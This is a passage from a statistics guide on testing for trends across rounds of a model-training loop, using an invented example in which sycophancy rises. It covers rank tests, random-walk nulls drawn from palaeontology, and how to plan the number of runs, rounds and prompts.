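Senn, Stevens and Chaturvedi, in *Repeated measures in clinical trials*, propose regression through the origin as a compromise between measuring a trend and measuring an average. In a loop, this would mean subtracting the round-0 score from the others and fitting a line that starts at zero. The resulting slope is more sensitive to errors in the round-0 score than the ordinary slope is. With five scores, a one-point error there changes it by 0.33 points per round, instead of 0.2. The method therefore works best when all the runs share a starting model that the researcher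 has scored very precisely.

### A worked example

Suppose three runs of the invented loop produce the scores below, in percent, each measured on 400 fresh prompts. The numbers in brackets are ranks within each run. The net changes are 4, 8 and 12 points, as in the previous section's example.

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Slope (points per round) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
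| Run A | 20 (1) | 21 (2) | 23.5 (4) | 23 (3) | 24 (5) | 1.0 |
| Run B | 19 (1) | 22 (3) | 21 (2) | 26 (4) | 27 (5) | 2.0 |
| Run C | 21 (1) | 25 (2) | 26 (3) | 31 (4) | 33 (5) | 3.0 |
| Total of ranks | 3 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 15 | |

Page's statistic is

L = 1×3 + 2×7 + 3×9 + 4×11 + 5×15 = 163.

The maximum L is 165, for three runs in perfect order, and each adjacent swap lowers it by one. Of the 120³ = 1,728,000 combinations, 1 gives 165, 12 give 164 and 57 give 163, so the exact p-value for the observed L of 163 is 70/1,728,000, or about 0.00004. The normal approximation has a mean of 135 and a variance of 75, which puts L 3.23 standard deviations above the mean and gives a p-value of 0.0006. This approximate p-value is far too large, whereas the one in the teaching example was too small.

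For the slope test, run A has a slope of (−40 − 21 + 23 + 48)/10 = 1.0, and runs B and C have slopes of 2.0 and 3.0 by the same formula. The three slopes average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so t = 2.0/(1.0/√3) = 3.46. With 2 degrees of freedom, the one-sided p-value is 0.037 and the two-sided p-value is 0.074. The 95% confidence interval for the average slope runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points per round.

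The one-sided p-values differ by a factor of about 900 because the tests have different null hypotheses. Page's null is that none of the runs has a trend. Each run adds evidence against this, and even run A, with one swap, would have a Mann-Kendall p-value of 0.042 by itself. The slope test's null is that the average slope is zero over all the runs the recipe could produce. This test uses only the three runs' slopes, and their spread determines the error bar.

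The difference matters if seeds alone can make a run's scores rise or fall. Suppose the slopes vary normally around zero, and the scores are precise enough that every run rises or falls at every round. All three runs will rise one time in eight, giving a Page's p-value of 1/1,728,000 even though the recipe has no tendency in either direction. Page's test correctly indicates that these runs have trends, but a researcher who attributes them to the recipe will be wrong 12.5% of the time, compared with 5% for the one-sided slope test at the 5% level.

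Three slopes are too few to check whether slopes are normally distributed. A sign test avoids that assumption by using only whether each slope is positive or negative. If each run is as likely to fall as to rise, the probability that all of them rise is 1/8 for three runs, 1/16 for four and 1/32 (0.031) for five, so the test needs at least five runs to reach the one-sided 5% level.

### When every score comes from a different run

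The Jonckheere-Terpstra test is for independent groups. In a training loop, the groups would be independent if some runs stopped after round 1, others after round 2 and others after round 3, with each run scored only at its end. The test compares every score with every score from a later round. As in Mann-Kendall, the statistic is the number of rising pairs minus the number of falling pairs. With one run per round, the two tests are identical.

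Terpstra (1953), in *The exact probability distribution of the T statistic for testing against trend*, tabulated exact probabilities for three groups of up to five observations each. With two runs per round, there are 6!/(2!×2!×2!) = 90 equally likely arrangements, so perfect separation of the rounds has a p-value of 1/90, or 0.011. This design takes six runs, while two runs scored at all three rounds could reach 0.028 under Page's null. An advantage of separate runs is that an accident in one run's early rounds cannot affect the scores for other rounds.

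If each run has a score for every round, the Jonckheere-Terpstra test is a poor choice. It would compare round 1 of run A with round 2 of run C, so differences in level between runs would obscure the trend. It would also treat scores from the same run as independent.

### Counting answers as if they were runs

The Cochran-Armitage test takes the number of yes-or-no answers of each kind in each round. With n answers per round for rounds 0 to 4, its statistic is

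z = n Σⱼ (j − 2)pⱼ / √(10n p̄(1 − p̄)),

where pⱼ is the proportion of sycophantic answers in round j and p̄ is the proportion over all rounds. This is the slope of the proportions divided by the standard error it would have if every answer were independent and the true rate never changed.

The test suits a claim about one run if each round uses fresh, unrelated prompts and the model answers each prompt once. If the measured scores in a single run of the invented loop equalled the true rates, which rise from 20% to 28%, z would be 2.96 and the one-sided p-value about 0.0015. That would be good evidence of a trend across the five models from that run.

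Suppose a researcher pools the three runs from the worked example, giving 1,200 answers per round. The average slope is still 2 points per round, but z is 5.1 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.0000002, compared with 0.037 from the slope test. This is pseudoreplication, because the calculation counts 6,000 answers as independent repeats of a recipe that ran only three times. The Jonckheere-Terpstra test has the same problem when applied to individual answers, such as ratings from 1 to 100.

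More prompts make the error worse, as they did for the net change in the previous section. Averaging within each unit first avoids the error. *Effect of Growth-promoting Drug on the Weights of Chickens*, a teaching example for Page's test, used the average weights of 24 groups of chickens, in eight blocks with three doses each. The chickens in each group lived and fed together. Page's L was 109, and the exact p-value was about 0.00035.

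If every round uses the same prompts, the Cochran-Armitage test does not account for the pairing, which usually makes the standard error too large and hides real trends. For a claim about one run, the researcher can instead compute a slope for each prompt and analyse the average slope, which accounts for the pairing if the prompts are unrelated to one another. Page's test can also use prompts as rows, but its result then applies only to the models from that run.

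### Trends that bend or level off

A test for a straight-line slope can detect a trend that is not straight. If the true levels are 20%, 28%, 28%, 28% and 28%, the slope is 1.6 points per round, but describing the result that way would be misleading because the whole change took place in round 1.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the trend never falls. It finds the never-falling series closest to the scores by averaging neighbours that are out of order. Run B's scores of 19, 22, 21, 26 and 27 become 19, 21.5, 21.5, 26 and 27. The fitted curve is useful for plotting, but it is not evidence of a trend, because the method would also fit a never-falling series to pure noise. A test has to compare how well the curve fits these scores with how well such curves fit scores that have no trend.

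Tukey's trend test, which comes from studies of drug doses, fits separate lines against the dose, its rank and its logarithm. It uses the largest of the three t statistics and adjusts the p-value for having tried all three. For consecutive rounds, the round number and its rank give the same result, so only the logarithm adds a different test. The logarithm gives more weight to early changes and suits a behaviour that levels off. Since the logarithm of 0 is undefined, a researcher who counts from round 0 could use log(1 + round).

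Stadler also recommends deciding in advance whether the behaviour is expected to keep rising or level off, then fitting and comparing models of both shapes. Five scores from one run can rarely distinguish the two, so this approach is more practical with many runs or rounds.

### A default choice

For a claim about a training recipe, the best default is to fit a slope to each run and apply a t-test to the slopes, preferably from at least five runs. The researcher should choose the direction and the round scale in advance, plot every run, and report the individual slopes along with their average and its confidence interval. If the slopes look far from normally distributed, the sign test is a useful check.

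A positive slope does not guarantee an ordered trend. True levels of 10%, 30%, 29%, 28% and 27% have a slope of 3.2 points per round, but the level falls in six of the ten pairs of rounds. If the claim depends on the order, each run's S can replace its slope as the summary. S has few possible values, so the sign test is then safer than the t-test.

With only one run, the slope averaged over prompts can support a claim about the models from that run. If only the scores are available, the exact Mann-Kendall p-value is an alternative, provided it is plausible that the scores would be exchangeable if there were no trend.

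The slope test is usually less sensitive than Page's L, and with three runs the difference can be large. It is still the better default because its error bar reflects the variation between runs, which is the uncertainty that matters for a recipe. It also estimates the size of the trend in points per round and remains valid when scores within a run depend on one another.

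## When each round inherits from the last

The exact p-values of the Mann-Kendall and Page tests depend on the exchangeable null, which assumes that every ordering of a run's scores is equally likely. Carry-over between rounds usually makes this assumption false in a training loop. In a series of five scores from rounds 0 to 4, one accidental rise in round 1 can lift every later score too. Round 0 then scores lower than each of the other four rounds, and those four rising pairs count as evidence of a trend in a rank test.

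### Carry-over through weights and through data

If each round continues from the previous weights, it inherits any random changes from earlier rounds. Resetting the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the previous model still generated the training data.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, give a minimal example in which the "model" is a single estimated average. The first round estimates it from n real observations. Each later round averages n new draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on the previous estimate. Only data pass from round to round, and nothing pushes the estimate up or down. But each round adds a sampling error with variance 1/n that later rounds don't undo, so after T rounds the estimate's variance is T/n.

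The same thing could happen to a sycophancy rate. Suppose a model gives sycophantic answers 20% of the time and writes 400 answers to train the next model. The sycophantic share of those answers has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 percentage points. If the next model reproduced that share exactly, its true rate would move by about 2 points at random, and the round after that would start from the new rate. Larger training sets make these steps smaller. In the example from Xu and colleagues, doubling the dataset every round keeps the variance below 2/n however long the loop runs.

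A behaviour can sometimes pass through data that do not visibly contain it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a model to love wolves and had it write sequences of three-digit numbers. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on the numbers alone. In one setting, 50.4% of the copies' answers mentioned wolves, up from 8.9% before training. The seed used to generate the numbers affected the result much more than the training seed. The share was only 12.9% when they tested the same copies without the system prompt (the standing instructions) used in training, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on. Filtering sycophantic answers out of the training data may therefore remove most of the carry-over, but it can't guarantee removing all of it.

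### The random-walk null

A simple model separates carry-over from evaluation noise:

μⱼ = μⱼ₋₁ + g + wⱼ

yⱼ = μⱼ + eⱼ

Here μⱼ is the true level after round j and yⱼ is the measured score. The drift g is the change the recipe adds per round, averaged over all possible runs. The random step wⱼ is the accidental change in round j, and eⱼ is evaluation noise. The error eⱼ affects only the score for round j, whereas the step wⱼ affects that score and all later ones. The random-walk null is the hypothesis that g = 0.

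If the random steps are independent with standard deviation τ, and every score has the same standard error SE, the net change over k rounds has variance

Var(yₖ − y₀) = kτ² + 2SE².

The first term grows with every round. The second does not, because a net change always compares two scores.

### How often chance produces a rising series

Suppose first that there is no evaluation noise, and that the random steps are independent draws from one distribution symmetric around zero. The four steps between five scores are then all upward with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, compared with 1/120 under the exchangeable null.

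DeFord and Moore (2017), in *Random Walk Null Models for Time Series Data*, prove the general version. For n scores, the probability of a perfect rise is 1/n! if the scores are independent and 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ if they follow a symmetric random walk. They also prove that no ordering of a symmetric walk is more likely than a perfect rise or a perfect fall, so the patterns that look most like a steady trend are among those that chance produces most often. They then tabulated the orderings of four consecutive daily closing values of the S&P 500 share index. The exchangeable null, under which all orderings are equally likely, had about 12 times the squared error of a random walk.

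With five scores, the one-sided Mann-Kendall test at the 5% level allows at most one adjacent swap, which gives it a nominal false-positive rate of 4.2%. Under the random-walk null, the five orderings that pass have these probabilities:

| Ordering of the scores | What the steps must do | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rise | All four go up | 1/16 |
| Rounds 0 and 1 swapped | Only step 1 goes down, and it is smaller than step 2 | 1/16 × 1/2 = 1/32 |
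| Rounds 1 and 2 swapped | Only step 2 goes down, and it is smaller than steps 1 and 3 | 1/16 × 1/3 = 1/48 |
| Rounds 2 and 3 swapped | Only step 3 goes down, and it is smaller than steps 2 and 4 | 1/16 × 1/3 = 1/48 |
| Rounds 3 and 4 swapped | Only step 4 goes down, and it is smaller than step 3 | 1/16 × 1/2 = 1/32 |
| Any of these | | 1/6 |

Each pattern of ups and downs has probability 1/16. The factor of 1/2 or 1/3 is the chance that the falling step is the smallest of the two or three steps compared. The total is 3/48 + 3/48 + 2/48 = 8/48, so the test gives a false positive one time in six, four times as often as it should.

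Adding rounds increases the false-positive rate. With six scores, a rise with at most one pair out of order has a nominal p-value of 0.0083, but its probability under the random-walk null is 3/32, or 9.4%. In a very long series, the one-sided false-positive rate approaches 50%, because a random walk almost always drifts far enough for the test to detect a trend, which is equally likely to be upward or downward.

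Evaluation noise brings the rates closer to their nominal values. If the random steps and the evaluation noise are both normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, the probability that five scores rise at every step is about 2.5%, three times the nominal 0.8%. Measuring each round more precisely raises this probability towards 1/16.

### What happens to the 8-point rise

In the invented loop, random steps of 2 points in each round raise the variance of the four-round net change from 2 × 2² = 8 to 4 × 2² + 8 = 24. The standard error grows from 2.8 to 4.9 points. For a measured rise of 8 points, the z-score drops from 2.83 to 1.63 and the one-sided p-value increases from 0.002 to 0.05.

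More prompts help only a little. The last column of the table gives the false-positive rate of a one-sided 5% test that accounts for evaluation noise but not for the random steps.

| Prompts per round | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the net change | z for a rise of 8 points | False positives if the test ignores random steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 1.63 | 17% |
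| 1,600 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 1.89 | 29% |
| 40,000 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 45% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 50% |

Using the intermediate scores doesn't help much either. The slope of a line fitted to all five scores has a standard error of 1.20 points per round, so a slope of 2 points per round gives z = 1.67. Generalized least squares, which weights the scores optimally for this mixture of random steps and evaluation noise, gives the same z to two decimal places.

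### Minimal and directed trends

Palaeontologists have struggled with this problem for decades. A fossil sequence may have only a few samples, the measurements are noisy, and each population inherits its traits from the one before. In *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation* (2022), Mix recounts that David Raup began using a random walk as the null model for long-term trends in 1977. Ten years later, Fred Bookstein added sampling error, giving the model the same form as the random-walk null above.

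Mix distinguishes two kinds of trend. A minimal trend is a historical change too large for sampling error to explain. A directed trend is one that sampling error and random drift together are unlikely to explain. The 8-point rise in the invented loop is good evidence of a minimal trend (z = 2.83), but only borderline evidence of a directed one (z = 1.63). A minimal trend is enough for a claim about that run, but a claim that the recipe pushes models towards sycophancy requires a directed trend. According to Mix, the size of a directed trend measures the strength of the evidence that some directional cause exists, but not what that cause is or how strong it is.

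Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, apply this caution to their own evidence on human evolution. Across 111 collections of stone blades, width falls over time (rank correlation −0.38, p < 0.01). They point out that a rank correlation tests only the sign of a trend and cannot distinguish a directional walk from an unbiased one.

### Comparing direction, random walk and stasis

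The palaeontologist Gene Hunt proposed comparing several models instead of testing a single null hypothesis. Hunt's *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (2006) describes a sequence by the mean of its steps, which gives the direction, and their variance, which gives the volatility. In the directional model, both are estimated from the data. The random walk is the same model with the mean fixed at zero. In a third model, stasis, the trait fluctuates around a fixed level, and the fluctuations don't carry over from one step to the next.

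The comparison rests on each model's likelihood, the probability density it assigns to the observed data. Hunt and Carrano (2010), in *Likelihood Inference for Evolutionary Models*, give the log-likelihood of one observed step Δ as

log L = −½ log(2πV) − (Δ − M)² / (2V),

where M is the step the model predicts and V is its variance, including the sampling error of both measurements. Adding up the steps gives a total for each model. A model with more free parameters always fits at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so Hunt compares models by the Akaike information criterion, AIC = 2K − 2 log L, where K is the number of parameters and a lower value is better.

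Hunt's 2007 survey, *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, applied this method to more than 250 fossil sequences. Directional change was the best-supported model in only 5% of them, and the rest split almost equally between random walks and stasis. Hunt's lecture slides, *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, add that the sequences had between 6 and 114 samples and that sampling error made up 44% of the variance on average.

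The 5% probably underestimates how often evolution has a direction. Ben-Dor and Barkai report that more sensitive methods raise it to 13%. However, they think the sample over-represents directional lineages, because researchers preferred to study lineages that already seemed to show gradual change.

Short sequences make the directional model hard to support even when it is true. Hunt recommends a small-sample version of AIC, which adds 2K(K+1)/(n−K−1) for a model with K parameters. With the four steps of the invented loop (n = 4), the total penalty is 16 for the directional model (K = 2) and 4 for the random walk (K = 1). To be preferred, the directional model needs a likelihood about 400 times that of the random walk. But if the measured scores rose by exactly 2 points every round, as the true rates do, the ratio under the step-by-step formula would be only 2.7. A researcher using this method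 on five scores would choose the random walk and miss a real trend.

### Why one short run cannot measure its own random steps

*A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* (Ergon, 2026) tested Hunt's approach on sequences about as sparse as a long training loop. Each simulation took ten samples from a walk of 1,000 small steps, with a mean step of 0.1 and a step variance of 0.1. The average estimate of the mean step was accurate, but the step variance was nearly impossible to recover when the measurement error was realistic. The variance estimate was negative in about 40% of simulations, and in 44% when sampling was irregular. It was also negative in all four real fossil sequences that Ergon analysed.

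A variance cannot be negative, so the researcher has to set a negative estimate to zero, which turns the random walk into a straight line plus sampling error. Hunt's estimate of the slope could then differ by as much as 50% from the generalized least squares estimate, which Ergon recommends instead. The two differ partly because Hunt's formula treats the steps as separate observations. With evenly spaced and equally precise samples, the average step is the net change divided by the number of steps, so the samples between the first and last have no influence on it.

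Generalized least squares improves the slope estimate but does not make the error bar reliable. If the step variance is set to zero, the error bar covers only evaluation noise, as it would if there were no carry-over. In the invented loop, subtracting the expected evaluation noise from the observed variance of the four steps would give a negative estimate of the step variance nearly half the time. With no random steps, the estimate would be negative about 60% of the time, so a negative estimate is almost no evidence that the random steps are negligible.

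Ergon also simulated a more volatile walk, with the same mean step of 0.1 but a step variance of 10. Two runs of this process each appeared to have a clear trend, but in opposite directions.

### Remedies

With a single run, the simplest valid test is a t-test on the steps, because their spread includes both random steps and evaluation noise. If the steps are independent and normal and share one distribution, the t-test has the right error rate under the random-walk null, and evaluation noise makes it conservative. But it has very little power. In the invented loop, the average step is 2 points and the four steps would typically have a standard deviation of about 3.7, so t is about 1.1. With 3 degrees of freedom, t would need to reach 2.35 for significance.

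A researcher can do better by measuring the random steps separately. Training round 1 five times from the same starting model, with new data and new seeds, takes only four more rounds than the original loop. The variance of the five scores, minus the evaluation variance, estimates τ², and the formula above extends it to the whole loop. This assumes that random steps in later rounds are the same size and that every step persists, and both assumptions are doubtful. In the repeats by Roe and colleagues, for example, retraining the seeded model removed nearly all the amplification, so chance variation at the start mattered far more than later variation.

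Environmental scientists often correct for serial correlation, the tendency of neighbouring values to resemble each other. Corrected versions of the Mann-Kendall test estimate this correlation from the series and enlarge the variance of S to match. Prewhitening instead subtracts the estimated carry-over from each value before the test. These corrections work well only for long series, because a short one is not enough to estimate the correlation reliably. With five scores, the usual estimate of the correlation between neighbours can never exceed 0.5, even if every chance change carries over in full to later rounds. A perfectly straight rise gives an estimate of 0.4, so a trend can also be mistaken for carry-over.

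With independent runs, there is no need to estimate whether random changes within a run persist, fade or grow, because the t-test on slopes from the previous section already allows for them. The sign test also remains valid under a symmetric random walk, since each run is then as likely to rise as to fall.

Page's test lacks this protection because it assumes the scores within each run are exchangeable. If two runs of three scores are both in perfect order, the nominal p-value is 1/36, or 0.028. Under the random-walk null, the probability of that result is (1/4)², or 0.063.

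The sign test needs symmetry, which some behaviours lack. Xu and colleagues simulated a loop that repeatedly estimates the variance of its own output from 100 observations. The expected variance never changes, but most runs lose diversity while a few become far more varied. After 500 rounds, the variance had fallen below 5% of its starting value in more than 70% of runs. Over four rounds the asymmetry would be slight, but over many rounds a researcher should expect the diversity of a model's answers to fall in most runs, even if the average across runs does not.

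### Loops that pull back

In a random walk, the effects of chance changes persist indefinitely, but many loops have something that pulls the behaviour back, such as fresh human data or a return to the same initial weights. Roopnarine, Byars and Fitzgerald (1999), in *Anagenetic evolution, stratophenetic patterns, and random walk models*, object to treating the unbiased random walk as the only possible null for fossils, since other kinds of random motion could also serve. The review *Approaches to Macroevolution* concludes that fossil traits generally fall between a random walk and stasis in their behaviour, and closer to stasis.

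A small change to the model allows for this:

μⱼ − m = φ(μⱼ₋₁ − m) + wⱼ,

where m is a fixed point and φ is the share of any departure from it that survives a round. A value of 1 gives the random-walk null. With a value above 1, the loop amplifies its own accidents. The table applies this to the invented loop, with random steps of 2 points and a true starting level at the fixed point.

| Share surviving each round (φ) | Standard error of the net change | z for a rise of 8 points |
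|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.19 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 1 (random walk) | 4.9 | 1.63 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 1.30 |

If half of each departure disappears every round, the random walk overstates the noise, and a researcher who relies on it may dismiss a real trend. A weak pull makes little difference in a short loop. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) analyses a simplified language model that trains on a mixture of its predecessor's text and fresh real text. If a share α of the data is fresh, a share 1 − α of the previous error carries over. With 10% fresh data and large training sets of constant size, the expected squared error eventually levels off at about 5.3 times its value after the first round. After five rounds it is 3.4 times that value, compared with 5 times with no fresh data.

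Amplification is more dangerous because the random walk then understates the noise. The continual preference training that Roe and colleagues studied may be an example, since each round could reinforce any accidental difference between the latest model and the initial one.

A pull can also produce a real trend if the loop starts away from its fixed point. Suppose the starting level is 20%, the fixed point is 30% and each round closes half the remaining gap. Without random steps, the true levels are 20%, 25%, 27.5%, 28.8% and 29.4%. The recipe raises sycophancy, but each rise is half the size of the one before, so a statistical model with constant drift would wrongly predict a steady rise.

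Tests against a random walk can miss this kind of change. Hunt's slides describe a sequence of about 5,000 fossil sticklebacks from a lineage that gradually lost its armour. Independent evidence indicated that natural selection was responsible, but numerous tests had failed to find a direction. When Hunt and colleagues fitted a model with a pull towards an optimum, it beat the random walk decisively. That model has four parameters (the starting level, the optimum, the strength of the pull and the step variance), too many to estimate from five scores. Fitting it to a training loop would require several runs that share these parameters, or one run with far more rounds than most loops have.

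## Dividing a budget among prompts, rounds and runs

A researcher can spend a fixed budget on more prompts per round, more rounds per run or more runs. The best choice depends mainly on the evaluation noise in one score and the size of the random steps, which are the accidental changes that each round passes on to later ones. With even rough values for both, the researcher can predict how precise the estimated slope will be.

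### The variance of one run's slope

The fitted slope for scores y₀ to y₄ from rounds 0 to 4 is b = (−2y₀ − y₁ + y₃ + 2y₄)/10. Let σ be the standard deviation of the evaluation noise in each score, and τ the standard deviation of each random step. The noise terms and steps are all assumed to be independent.

Evaluation noise affects each score separately, so it contributes σ² times the sum of the squared weights, (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/100 = 0.10, to the variance of the slope. Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues (2018), in *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance*, give the general rule for studies that measure people repeatedly. The error variance of a slope is the variance of one measurement divided by the sum of squared deviations of the measurement times from their mean. That sum is 10 for these five rounds, which gives the same 0.10σ².

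A random step affects the scores of its own round and every later round, so its weight is the sum of those scores' weights.

| Random step in | Scores it affects | Weight in the slope | Weight squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | y₁ to y₄ | (−1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/10 = 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Round 2 | y₂ to y₄ | (0 + 1 + 2)/10 = 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Round 3 | y₃ and y₄ | (1 + 2)/10 = 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Round 4 | y₄ | 2/10 = 0.2 | 0.04 |

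The squared weights add up to 0.26, which gives

Var(b) = 0.10σ² + 0.26τ².

In the invented loop, both standard deviations are 2 points. The slope's variance is then 0.40 + 1.04 = 1.44, so its standard deviation is 1.2 points per round. Counting only evaluation noise would give √0.40, or 0.63, about half the correct value. A two-sided 5% test using 0.63 would give a false positive in about 30% of loops that have no drift.

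Ecologists face the same problem with animal counts. In *A better way to estimate population trends*, Humbert, Mills and colleagues (2009) simulated populations with both step and observation noise. Ordinary regression gave intervals that were much too narrow even when the step variance was a tenth of the observation variance, and longer series made this worse. In a loop with five scores, the same ratio would raise the false-positive rate only from 5% to about 8%.

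For a loop of k rounds, the multiplier of σ² is 12/(k(k+1)(k+2)) and that of τ² is 6(k²+2k+2)/(5k(k+1)(k+2)).

### More prompts

Quadrupling the number of prompts halves σ to 1 point but lowers the slope's standard deviation only from 1.2 to 1.07. Even with unlimited prompts it would be 1.02, because the random steps are real changes in the model.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, saw this limit in a speech-recognition model trained with six seeds. They measured the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served accent groups. A larger and better balanced test set, with 8,998 recordings instead of 2,333, made the evaluation interval nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

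Prompts are a better purchase if the claim covers only the run that took place, since its random steps are then part of the result. Miller gives the number of prompts needed to compare two fixed models on the same prompts:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance of the difference across questions, σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' prediction variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers they give per prompt. The two z values sum to 2.80 for 80% power at the two-sided 5% level. In Miller's example with no prediction noise and ω² = 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions.

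As an earlier section explained, it is better to use a given budget for new prompts than for repeated answers to the same prompts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a related average, showing that one answer per prompt gives the smallest variance when the total number of answers is fixed.

The prompts also have to come from different sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each template. The standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten variants each of ten templates. Qiu could predict this increase before drawing the test sets, using variances from a pilot on 15 other questions. The predicted factor was 3.49 and the measured factor was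 3.52 (both are medians over 20 ways of choosing the pilot).

### More rounds

Running the loop for eight rounds instead of four lowers the standard deviation of the slope to 0.78. The evaluation term shrinks by a factor of six and the step term by almost half.

This gain depends on the rise continuing at the same rate. Suppose the true level in the invented loop rises from 20% to 28% over four rounds and then stays there. The slope over eight rounds is then only 1.0 point per round, or 1.3 standard deviations. Stopping after round 4 would give a slope of 2.0 points per round, or 1.7 standard deviations, with half the training.

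The researcher doesn't have to score every round. See and Holmes (2015), in *Reducing bias and improving precision in species extinction forecasts*, simulated series of population counts that varied in length and number of observations. Trend estimates were more precise over longer periods, but the number of observations made no difference. Humbert and colleagues similarly recommend skipping some yearly counts if the saved effort goes into better counts or a longer series.

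In the invented loop, five scores with 400 prompts each use 2,000 answers. Using all 2,000 on rounds 0 and 4 lowers the standard deviation of the slope from 1.2 to 1.1. *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* similarly finds that, in studies of people, two measurements can capture linear change very well if the instrument is reliable and enough time passes between them. But two scores can support only a claim of net change, so a researcher who wants to claim an ordered trend has to score the middle rounds too.

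### More runs

Averaging the slopes of R independent runs divides the standard deviation by √R. If the true slope is 2 points per round, dividing it by the true standard error gives an expected t of 2/(1.2/√R). The table compares this value with the threshold for a two-sided t-test at the 5% level.

| Runs | Expected t | Threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 12.71 | 15% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 4.30 | 37% |
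| 4 | 3.3 | 3.18 | 61% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 2.78 | 79% |
| 6 | 4.1 | 2.57 | 90% |

The expected t is well below the threshold with three runs and well above it with five. Most of this improvement comes from the falling threshold, because the expected t grows slowly.

The threshold is high for small R because the test has to estimate the spread between runs from the same few slopes. Three slopes can lie close together by chance, which makes the standard error too small and t too large. If the slopes are normally distributed, the standard deviation estimated from three runs will be less than half the true value 22% of the time, compared with 9% for five runs. The threshold has to be high enough to keep false positives at 5% despite these underestimates, which become much rarer with each of the first few extra runs. Beyond about ten runs the threshold can fall only slightly further, since it is 2.26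 for ten and never drops below 1.96.

The usual planning formula does not account for this effect. It gives ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.2/2)² = 2.8 runs for 80% power, but three runs have a power of only 37%. The error is small when the formula gives a large number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the version for comparing two recipes to a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 seeds per recipe, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes about 99.

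A quick correction is also unreliable with very few runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, calculate power by shifting the t distribution by the expected t. For the invented loop, this is nearly right with five runs (80%) but inaccurate with three (15%). Statistical software can calculate the exact power from the noncentral t distribution, as in the table.

If the researcher fixed the direction in advance and uses a one-sided 5% test, power rises to 59% with three runs and 92% with five.

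More runs also help if the true slope varies between seeds, which the formula doesn't account for. If the true slopes have a standard deviation of 1 point per round, the standard deviation of one run's fitted slope increases from 1.2 to 1.56. Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of this variation on the estimated average slope, but adding prompts or rounds does not.

### Pilot estimates

A researcher can estimate evaluation noise without any training by scoring the starting model and calculating σ from its answers to the individual prompts. Using the same prompts in every round of a run reduces the relevant noise. By the rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, this pairing amounts to halving σ² in the formula, which lowers the slope's standard deviation from 1.2 to 1.11.

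A pilot can also show which kind of evaluation noise to reduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) ran a pilot with 30 multiple-choice questions. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so Messing planned to use the other 170 available questions before adding alternative wordings of the instructions.

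The step size is harder to estimate. The method in the previous section is to train round 1 several times from the same starting model and subtract σ² from the variance of the scores. With only three such models, the result is almost useless. Even if their scores had a variance of 8, the true total variance for the invented loop, the 95% confidence interval for τ would run from 0 to about 18 points, and with five models from 0 to about 8. See and Holmes had the same difficulty with population counts, where estimating the step variance well took both longer series and more observations.

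Complete pilot runs use more of the budget, but they measure the spread of the slopes directly, without assuming that every random step persists. However, if three runs show a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% interval for the true value is 0.6 to 7.5, which is proportionally as wide as the one Kirouane and Petrocheilos found for three seeds in Greek. With the same observed standard deviation, the interval is 0.7 to 3.4 for five runs and 0.8 to 2.2 for ten, which is about the number of seeds *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests for a pilot.

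A cautious researcher therefore plans with a value near the top of the plausible range, such as the 80% upper confidence limit. This limit is 2.1 times the estimate from three runs and 1.6 times the estimate from five. With an estimate of 1.2, the researcher would plan about 15 runs after a three-run pilot or nine after a five-run pilot. A larger pilot can thus save more runs in the main experiment than it adds.

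Another option is to pool repeats from several related recipes. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested 16 configurations of a small language model, running one of them five times and the other 15 twice. If s² is the variance of the five runs and δ is the difference between the two runs in a pair, the pooled variance is

(4s² + ½Σδ²)/19.

The five runs contribute four degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the spread) and each pair contributes one, for a total of 19. This narrows the 95% interval for the standard deviation to between 0.76 and 1.46 times the estimate. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly pools repeats from five tokenizers, the programs that split text into units for a model.

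Pooling is reliable only if the recipes have similar run-to-run variation. Ginjala and colleagues found that they needed more than twice as many seeds for one training-set size as for another. They recommend estimating the variation separately for each setting and describe their own seed counts as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

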